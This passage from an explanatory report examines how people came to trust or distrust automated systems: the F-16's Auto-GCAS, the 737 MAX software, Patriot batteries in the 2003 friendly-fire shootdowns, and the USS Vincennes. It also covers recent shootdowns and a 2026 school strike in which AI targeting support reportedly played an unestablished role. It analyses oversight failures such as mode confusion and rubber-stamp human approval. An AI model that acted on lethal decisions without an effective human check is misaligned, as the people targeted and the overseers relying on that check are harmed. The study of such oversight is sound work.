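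Some of the distrust had little to do with how well the system worked. Koltai and colleagues heard a rumor that it had failed in a crash, but the aircraft involved did not have it. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had used a different system. The researchers also found that some decision-makers believed good pilots do not crash, a view summed up in the saying that such accidents weed out "the weak". Several test pilots thought the system would benefit their colleagues but that they did not need it themselves, a belief that gives a pilot a reason to switch it off.

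Trust could also lead to misuse. Three of the 15 pilots said the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. The chevrons help pilots understand the system, but they might also encourage risk-taking, since they show how close a pilot can get to the ground before the jet takes over. Test pilots who worked on development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested the system for operational use wanted them on.

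Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that people so closely involved in the program may have been biased in its favor. They also could not establish what caused the pilots' trust, since they did not run an experiment. Their evidence is strongest on the reasons for distrust, because supporters of the system had little motive to exaggerate them.

### Pilots in ordinary service

Operational pilots had no such stake in the system's success. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes plans for a four-year field study of how these pilots' trust developed. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported on the first year in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They found that F-16 pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately, based on interviews about how pilots had formed their opinions, how well they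 understood the system and whether it had changed their flying.

Pilots trusted the system partly because it had saved lives. They also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which surprised the researchers. Fear of embarrassment might otherwise have led pilots to switch the system off. But the researchers again found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew, which supported the test pilots' worry about them.

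When the system went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware, so they kept trusting the software. That is reasonable if the hardware was at fault. But sound software does not help a pilot in a dive if the navigation unit has failed, so calibrated trust has to reflect the reliability of the whole system.

Soon after the system entered service, a separate online survey asked 142 operational pilots about their trust in it and their experience with it. Only about 12% (roughly 17 pilots) had experienced an activation. The others must have formed their opinion from training, colleagues' stories and their knowledge of how the system worked. Yet the operational pilots' attitudes were similar to those of the test pilots, who had deliberately triggered the system many times. This suggests that pilots can come to trust a system that almost never activates, provided they hear credible accounts of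 what it does.

### Tests, saves and failures

Lyons and colleagues report that test pilots found the system highly reliable in operational testing. Its designers meant it to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions that had happened in the past. The design presumably cannot prevent the remaining 2% even when everything works.

Sources differ on how many pilots and aircraft the system has saved in service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and the head of its Israeli branch repeated those figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

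The published totals have grown much more slowly since 2020. In an earlier account, the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the system with saving ten aircraft between 2014 and July 2020, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, it would have saved about 11 more by December 2026, but the highest published total has risen by only two. Perhaps fewer pilots are getting into trouble, or the public count is out of date.

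Failures are harder to count. There appears to be no published investigation of a crash in which the system was on and failed to prevent the impact. Popular Science mentions a member of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, who died in 2018 after blacking out during training. That death would count as a failure only if the jet had the system and it was switched on. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that a test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, so the system has had faults. A pilot deciding how far to trust it would want to know how often it acted unnecessarily and how often it failed to act, as well as how many people it saved.

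The US Navy has since chosen automatic recovery too, although its Super Hornet fighters already had a ground warning system. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that the Navy wrote in its 2026 budget request that Auto-GCAS could have prevented several fatal accidents in this family of aircraft over two decades. Installation is about to begin, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. A similar system is ready for the older Hornets, according to Briggs's *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (2026).

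### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner also had software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilot when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told airline pilots that the software existed.

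Those pilots could override the software by countering each push with a switch on the control column, or stop it for good by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. But the software soon pushed the nose down again after each correction, and the pilots on the first flight never cut the power. A different crew had the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight, cut the power and landed safely without knowing the cause.

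After the first crash, Boeing and the US regulator reminded airlines of the power switches, and Boeing also told them about the software. This information helped the crew on the second flight identify a remedy, and they cut the power. But they could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying, and they apparently switched the power back on.

### Why pilots came to accept Auto-GCAS

The two systems differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The older ground warnings are a useful third case because they had the same purpose as Auto-GCAS and pilots still turned them off.

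| | Auto-GCAS | Older ground warnings | 737 MAX software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Purpose pilots shared | Yes | Yes | Yes, to keep the aircraft's handling predictable |
| Pilots knew about it | Yes | Yes | Not before the first crash |
| Unwanted activations | Rare | Frequent | Repeated once the sensor failed |
| Visible saves | Yes | Hard to see, because the pilot made the recovery | None known |

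A narrow task and a shared purpose cannot explain acceptance alone, because all three systems had both. Disclosure cannot explain it alone either, since pilots knew about the older warnings and rejected them, and they resisted Auto-GCAS for years while knowing its purpose. But disclosure was probably necessary, because without it a pilot whose jet suddenly pulled up would have no reason to assume the maneuver was meant to help.

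The best-supported explanation for pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS is that it avoids unwanted activations. Test pilots gave this as their main reason for trusting it, and it distinguishes Auto-GCAS from the warnings that pilots turned off. Pilots seem to trust the system because it acts only when an alert pilot would already have done so, and then gives the controls back. Acting rarely would not be enough by itself, because the 737 MAX software was also meant to act rarely.

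The test pilots accepted the system before it had saved anyone in service, so they did not need visible saves to accept it. Saves probably mattered more to operational pilots, most of whom had never felt the system activate. But saves alone cannot explain why operational pilots accepted it, because if the system had made the same number of saves but interrupted them frequently, they might well have responded to it as they did to the warnings.

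### Whether this carries over to weapons

The harm a mistake can do is the greatest obstacle to applying these findings to weapons. Suppose failing to act when action is needed does harm L, and acting needlessly does harm C. Acting is then worthwhile when the probability that it is needed exceeds C/(C + L). If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pull-up, the threshold is about 0.1%, so a jet should take over on very slight evidence. Auto-GCAS's designers nevertheless insisted on near certainty, because pilots who experienced false alarms would switch off the protection. For a missile battery, if shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as losing the airfield, the threshold is 50%. The friendly pilot also cannot recover from the machine's error.

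The fighter's software also has an easier task than an air defense system, because the ground does not move and the software has a map of it. Even extending the software to prevent collisions between aircraft proved difficult. The Air Force Research Laboratory had a working version in 2017 but, by its later account, still lacked a suitable data link for jets to share their positions. An air defense system has to identify aircraft that may not be sharing any data.

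Pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS may not transfer easily to other machines either. Researchers interviewed more than 160 fighter pilots about automatic avoidance of other aircraft and about autonomous wingmen, both of which are much closer to Auto-GCAS than a missile battery is. The pilots worried about interference during operations and wanted to know what the machine was going to do and what it could not do.

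The timing rule could still be useful for a battery such as the Patriot, which might hold its fire until the last moment when an interception could work, so that the crew has as long as possible to veto the shot. Waiting might rule out a second shot, so commanders would have to judge whether the extra seconds were worth it. Researchers could also copy the 1997 flight tests by measuring when experienced crews choose to fire in simulated raids, then setting the automatic mode to act no earlier.

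Pilots who leave Auto-GCAS on accept a risk to themselves in return for protection. When a crew leaves an air-defense battery in automatic mode, much of the risk falls on friendly pilots who had no say in the decision. Those pilots could reasonably object, however much the crew trusts the machine.

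## Investigations of real engagements

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. One of them, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, had written in his last email home that avoiding American Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. Unlike White, the soldiers who fired the missiles had some control over them, and investigators tried to establish why it was not enough to prevent the deaths.

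### Patriot's two modes

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a Patriot air defense crew shares its work with the computer. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The radar detects an object and the software classifies it. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement (management by exception). The crew can also abort a missile in flight, so it can still override the system for a short time after launch.

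A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the rules for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly jets and enemy missiles both fly and the software can more easily confuse them. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. He thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. Afterwards it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers, the opposite of what a highly automated system needs according to Bainbridge's theory.

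Hawley writes that automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions, so a crew that wanted help with ballistic missiles had to hand over most of the engagement to the computer.

### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

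The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry into a Patriot battery's firing on the jet. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the symbol on the screen indicated that it was coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried it with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

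A minute is much longer than the ten-second countdown in the opening missile example, and probably long enough for a crew to check one track against other information, but this crew had very little. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the jet. The battery's equipment for the other mode was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Neither the airmen nor the soldiers knew about the fault.

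The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without a direct link to its headquarters, not that the weapon chose targets by itself. According to the published summary, the crew launched the missile, but the summary does not specify the battery's mode. The crew would have approved a wrong shot if the battery was in semi-automatic mode, or failed to veto one if it was in automatic mode.

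The inquiry found eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its rules. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognizing false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, gave more weight to the jet's transponder failure. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials said that this failure led to the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

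The two accounts are compatible. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and narrower criteria might have too. Transponders can fail in any war, but the Army could have narrowed the criteria before this one began.

The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. This finding gives some support for applying Auto-GCAS's timing rule to air defense, but less for the view that this crew should have waited, because a delay might have killed them if the jet had been a real anti-radiation missile.

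### The Navy F/A-18

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that between the two shootdowns a US aircraft fired on a friendly Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy one.

After the loss of the Tornado, units began to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, with the computer tracking and classifying targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a second look before each shot. In effect, the practice restored a consent step to a system set to management by exception.

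On April 2, White was flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala. In Hawley's account, the Patriot system showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile, found none and locked on to White's jet.

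Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Either would be mode confusion. The standby arrangement made that mistake unusually dangerous because the command "ready", which sounds like a preparation that a commander can reverse, also gave permission to fire.

Central Command's summary tells the story differently. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports its main points:

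| | Central Command's summary | Hawley's account in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the crews saw | Two batteries and the command center mistook the jet for a missile | A false track with no missile behind it |
| The decision to fire | The command center ordered the launch of two missiles | The tactical director ordered launchers to ready and did not intend to fire |
| Discipline | None warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand |

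Some of the differences between these accounts can be reconciled. Hawley himself calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage", and a short summary could easily have reported it as one. The Army board could also have recommended a reprimand that senior officers later rejected. The accounts of what the radar detected are harder to reconcile, and Hawley's own vary. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he wrote that Patriot had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, and did not mention a false track. The full investigation might explain the difference, but only the summary is public.

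According to that summary, the second battery's report made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But the second report added little evidence if the two batteries' errors were not independent, for example because the same interference affected both or because the first report had led the second crew to expect a missile. The crews may have had no way to tell whether this was the case.

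NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details. This seems to conflict with Hawley's view that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be true if the crews had learned habits that departed from the written procedures.

The Air Force, which controlled all air defense in the war, then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the decision practically took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed stopping. Within two weeks, commanders had gone from relying on the system too much to barely using it.

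### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

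The share of alarms that are false depends on the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misreads one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile and catches every real missile. With 41,000 sorties and nine enemy missiles, it will raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so about four alarms in 13 will be false. If the enemy fires 900 missiles instead, about four alarms in 904 will be false.

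| | Illustration, 9 missiles | Illustration, 900 missiles | US Patriot engagements in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| False alarms | About 4 | About 4 | Unknown |
| Engagements of friendly aircraft | Up to 4 | Up to 4 | 2 |
| False share | 31% of alarms | 0.5% of alarms | 18% of engagements |

The software is equally accurate in both illustrations, but almost every alarm in the heavy raid would be correct, while nearly a third of those in the light raid would be false. Officers who relied on the system's record in tests with many missiles could therefore have badly misjudged how far to trust it over Iraq.

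The actual figure, two fratricides in 11 engagements, counts shots rather than alarms, so it is not directly comparable with the 31%. Crews may have rejected other false alarms, but nobody has published a count. If they rejected many, the human check worked better than the two fratricides suggest, but if they rejected none, it hardly worked at all. The sample is also very small, and 11 engagements are compatible with a long-run fratricide share anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

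The error rate per sortie may also be the wrong measure. The Defense Science Board noted that 60 batteries watching 41,000 flights could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. With two million observations, two fatal errors would be a rate of one in a million, an excellent result in almost any test. If a false track led to White's death, the number of radars operating near each other might matter more than the number of flights.

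Knowing the odds better would not by itself have solved the crews' problem. In the illustration with nine missiles, an alarm is genuine 69% of the time. A crew that knew this, had no other evidence and considered losing the airfield as bad as killing a friendly crew should still fire at every alarm. It would shoot down four friendly aircraft even though its trust in the alarms was perfectly calibrated. To do better, it would need evidence that distinguishes missiles from friendly aircraft.

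IFF should have supplied that evidence, but the board found that its encrypted mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1% of friendly flights fail to reply. That is 410 flights in a month with nine missiles, so a missing reply alone would be weak evidence that a track was hostile. Links to other units could have helped, but the board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

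Crews could also have trusted some labels more than others. All nine genuine targets that US batteries engaged were ballistic missiles. The one supposed anti-radiation missile they engaged was the Tornado, and its crew was killed. A soldier who knew that Iraq was unlikely to fire anti-radiation missiles would have had good reason to doubt that label while still trusting the ballistic missile label. Lee and See call this kind of selective trust specificity, but training had not given crews the information they needed for it.

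### Hawley and the Army board

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigation files, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

The team traced the shootdowns to decisions that the Army and its contractors had made years before. Engineers had followed the pattern Bainbridge described, without working out which tasks they were leaving to operators or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but neither training nor tactics reflected this. Instructors taught routines, and the Army's personnel system put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley argues that by the time the war began, crews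 were predisposed to accept whatever the computer displayed.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls the failure a "loss of effective control". He argues that to have such control, a crew needs enough awareness and expertise to understand what it is deciding. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. An Army investigation board also faulted the training, writing that Patriot was too lethal to leave to crews "trained to such a limited standard".

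The Army's board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile that killed White, because it judged that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias by giving people an account of a nineteenth-century war and telling some of them how it ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to judge as if they did not know it.

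The board's claim that the evidence was in the data is compatible with Hawley's claim that the director could not have been expected to use it. An investigator who knows that the track was false can look for the reading that shows it. The director had only seconds, did not know that any reading was wrong, and may not have realized that a missile was about to launch. A fair test would show the same screens at the same speed to other qualified directors, mixed in with real missile tracks, and count how many aborted the shot at the false track but let the real interceptions continue. If only aborted shots counted, a director who aborted everything would pass. The public accounts mention no such test.

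Only Hawley's side of the argument is available in any detail, because the board's reports are classified. He also had a stake in it, since he had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and was vindicated by the shootdowns. A specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Because he wrote the warning 11 years before the shootdowns, it cannot come from hindsight and is better evidence than any explanation written afterwards.

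Still, the paper doesn't fully support Hawley's claim that the shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen". Patriot crews had used automatic mode in 1991 without shooting down a friendly aircraft, and over Iraq they shot down friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties. A general warning that people supervise automation badly would have been forgotten if there had been no shootdowns, and would have seemed equally wise after one or ten.

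Hindsight also distorts longer lists of causes. In his thesis on the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) observes that many accident analyses stop once they find an operator to blame, because it is hard to identify an event that caused a decision. He proposes examining the whole organization instead, including why each decision made sense to the person who made it. That is fairer to operators, and the British inquiry's eight factors are closer to this approach than to blaming the crew. But investigators who look for shortcomings after an accident will nearly always find some. To judge whether the missing IFF codes mattered, one would want to know how many other batteries lacked them and shot nobody down. Investigators rarely collect that information, because inquiries are opened only after accidents.

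### The USS *Vincennes*

Even if crews trusted Patriot too much, giving people more of the decision would not always prevent such disasters. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had an automatic mode, but the crew was not using it. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and his crew launched two missiles.

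Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which recovered the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had been climbing steadily since takeoff, inside a commercial air corridor, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members had told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward the ship. The nearby frigate *Sides* also tracked the aircraft as climbing.

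Fogarty's report suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part in the shootdown. The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, and once someone had identified it as an F-14, others interpreted what followed on that assumption. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

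Aegis had the right data but didn't show all of it clearly to the crew. The large screens showed the aircraft's position and course without its altitude. An operator had to read the altitude from a small numeric display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. One operator also picked up a military transponder code. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner had moved away, so that it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

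People misread or misreported what the system had measured, then made the decision themselves. This was not algorithm aversion, since nobody saw a correct reading and rejected it. There is also no good reason to think automatic mode would have spared the airliner, because the outcome would have depended on the rules someone had set for it and the identification the crew had entered.

The errors in the *Vincennes* shootdown and the two Patriot shootdowns had different sources, and each crew or commander had an override. In all three, people initially interpreted the aircraft as a threat and did not find a reason to change their minds before they fired. Moving the decision from the machine to a person would change where that interpretation comes from, but would not give the person a reason to abandon it.

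### Recent shootdowns

Another US cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024 as the jet prepared to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. A second jet had a near miss. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a Navy investigation that found rushed training and failed equipment contributed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ships had entered the Red Sea just a week before and were facing drones and cruise missiles from the Houthis in Yemen sooner than the crew expected. The equipment failures left the crew with a poor picture of the sky, as in the Tornado shootdown, and both crews had a real reason to expect an attack.

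Much less is known about the shootdown over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, the third day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation, but no official findings appear to have been published.

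"Air defenses" could mean a missile battery or a fighter. Within a day, unnamed people familiar with the incident had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti jet may have fired three missiles.

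Commentators still drew lessons from the shootdown. Three days after it, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said that the consensus pointed to a Patriot, despite the reports about a fighter, and linked the incident to the dangers of AI. In *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, Laird writes that operators looking at a cluttered radar picture followed their procedures correctly, and he blames allied forces for not sharing their tracks. He gives no source for this account.

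| Who or what fired | Evidence offered | What it would imply about control |
|---|---|---|
| A Kuwaiti fighter pilot | Unnamed sources; an inference from the crews' survival | A person probably chose each shot, so automation may have mattered little |
| A Patriot battery | An unspecified consensus | Possibly a repeat of 2003, depending on the mode |
| Air defense operators with separate radar pictures | None cited | Operators could refuse to fire but lacked the information to do so |

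The fighter theory has the best support, though all of it is anonymous or indirect. If it is right, the incident provides almost no evidence about automation that people cannot override, because a pilot can mistake a jet for an enemy even when no software is involved.

CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports a preliminary finding that another US aircraft shot down the F-16 on December 4, 2026. The pilot ejected, and a full investigation continues. Nothing published so far connects automation with the error. The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to the Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* (2026). Future investigators will need to avoid inferring the type of error from the new term, since a crew may aim accurately at an aircraft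 it has misidentified.

The Tornado, the aircraft shot down by the *Gettysburg* and the F-15Es were all lost within about a week of the start of an operation. Crews may have been unused to the conditions, or those days may have been the busiest. With so few cases, the timing could also be chance, and the latest F-16 does not fit the pattern because it was lost nine months into the war.

### The school in Minab

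An American cruise missile strike on a school in Iran killed 155 children and staff, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the school was in Minab and that about 120 children were killed. It also reports that Palantir's Maven, the targeting software used in the African Lion exercise, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

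Nobody has officially established what part, if any, AI played in the choice of the school. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

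These explanations can all be partly true, but they describe different failures of control. If the intelligence was out of date, the person who approved the strike may have seen a building wrongly listed as military, and might have approved it just as readily from a paper file. If someone warned that it was a school and others ignored the warning, people had the information and the power to stop the strike. Reliance on AI would be the main problem only if the software selected the school or made a doubtful target look certain, and people skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

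The speed of the campaign suggests that human review was rushed, but does not prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One team reviewing them in turn would have had almost no time to look for a school, but ten teams working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes for each target. Planners may also have studied many of the targets months before the war. To judge the human check, investigators would need to know how long the reviewers spent on this target, what they saw on screen, how old the images were and how often the reviewers had rejected other targets that day.

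Amodei's statement that a human decides describes management by consent. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September 16, 2026, hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, said a human's approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics center. None represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies it.

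Their testimony offers a well-supported argument about how such systems can fail, but it does not establish how this one did. The airline pilots who approved faulty maneuvers in a simulator and the rescuers who pressed the shock button while a bystander was touching the patient all consented without an adequate check. More unusually, the tactical director in 2003 authorized a launch without knowing it.

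A week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). This is also an allegation. To test it, the Pentagon would have to examine a sample of ordinary approved strikes, including successful ones, as well as its disasters, to see whether the people approving strikes usually checked them first.

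## Trials of training and design changes

After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, investigators asked the US Army to train its crews better and give them more say in each engagement. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) found in *Trusted Partners* that few US military research programs on autonomy or AI directly studied people's trust in machines. More often, researchers tried to build trust into the system through features such as explanations. Much of the evidence on which changes help therefore comes from students in simulations, most of whom could check the machine's output and reject it.

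### Retraining Patriot crews

The Army developed new Patriot software to correct faults that the war had exposed, and a test unit trained on it from fall 2005 to summer 2006. In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) report that the unit completed its training events but that its soldiers and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley and Mares attribute much of this failure to the Army's habit of teaching air battles as drills, in which crews learn a fixed routine.

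Hawley and Mares recommended training in two stages. Crews would first practice ordinary air battles until they could handle them reliably. They would then face confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises, and an instructor would explain immediately why each decision was right or wrong. Instructors would need a steady supply of new scenarios, because trainees start to recognize one after about three uses. Instructors would also have to present each surprise as one example of many, since a crew that has practiced only with a jet mislabeled as an anti-radiation missile may be no better prepared for a false track.

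One battalion already had a program with roughly this structure. New soldiers had 90 days to learn the basics, 180 days to qualify in a crew and 270 days to reach the most advanced level. Hawley and Mares liked the structure but thought the schedule was too short. They cited a rule of thumb that a novice needs 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. At that pace, a soldier would get about 1,850 hours in 270 days.

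Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) estimated in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that a US soldier could qualify for a Patriot crew position in eight or nine months. An Israeli Patriot control officer needed at least 31 months, and a US air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months. These figures cover only preparation time and do not measure how often people later catch a machine's errors. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the longer schedules are right.

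Hawley led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant, so he was partly judging how well the Army had followed his own advice. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) had no such stake and reached a similar conclusion. *Patriot*, its entry on the weapon for the 2016 fiscal year, states that in a test of one software version, training "remained inadequate" to prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had been in tests of two earlier versions.

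The details are in a classified report from April 2013, so the finding describes crews of about that time, but the 2016 entry still lists better training among the recommendations that the Army had not satisfactorily addressed. It also recommends that the Army choose test units with a typical range of soldier skill, which suggests that the crews in earlier tests may not have been typical. The finding is good evidence that the problem lasted for years after 2003, but it does not show which part of the training was failing.

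### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Army researchers and a contractor also developed a computer course to teach new crew members how experts make decisions. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes the course's design and a trial with 20 soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The course has five modules set in a fictional war in the southeastern United States. Soldiers look at a series of still radar pictures, read about the threat and the state of their battery, choose or rank possible actions, and mark the facts that influenced them. The later modules give less feedback, so soldiers have to recognize bad choices from their consequences.

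The problems have no single correct answer, so the software compares each soldier's ranking of the options with one agreed by a panel of four people with Patriot experience. It squares the difference between the two ranks for each option, then adds up the squares. For example, ranking the panel's first choice third adds (3 − 1)² = 4 points, and a perfect match scores zero. This rewards agreement with the panel, which is useful only as far as the panel is right. Some soldiers argued with the panel's answers, and one pointed out that their battery used different procedures.

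The soldiers spent an average of two hours and 13 minutes on the modules. Their scores fell from 76% in the first module to between 42% and 53% in the last three. The problems got harder, so these scores do not measure learning. Graves and colleagues relied instead on a questionnaire after the course, in which soldiers rated both their pre-course and current skills from 0 to 7.

| Skill | Before | After | p |
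|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work and task priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | 0.009 |
| Anticipating the intent of a track or hostile formation | 4.44 | 5.22 | 0.02 |
| Setting priorities for engaging targets | 4.28 | 5.06 | 0.026 |
| Countering wrongly classified tracks | 3.72 | 4.33 | 0.05 |
| Countering a coordinated attack on the battery | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.08 |

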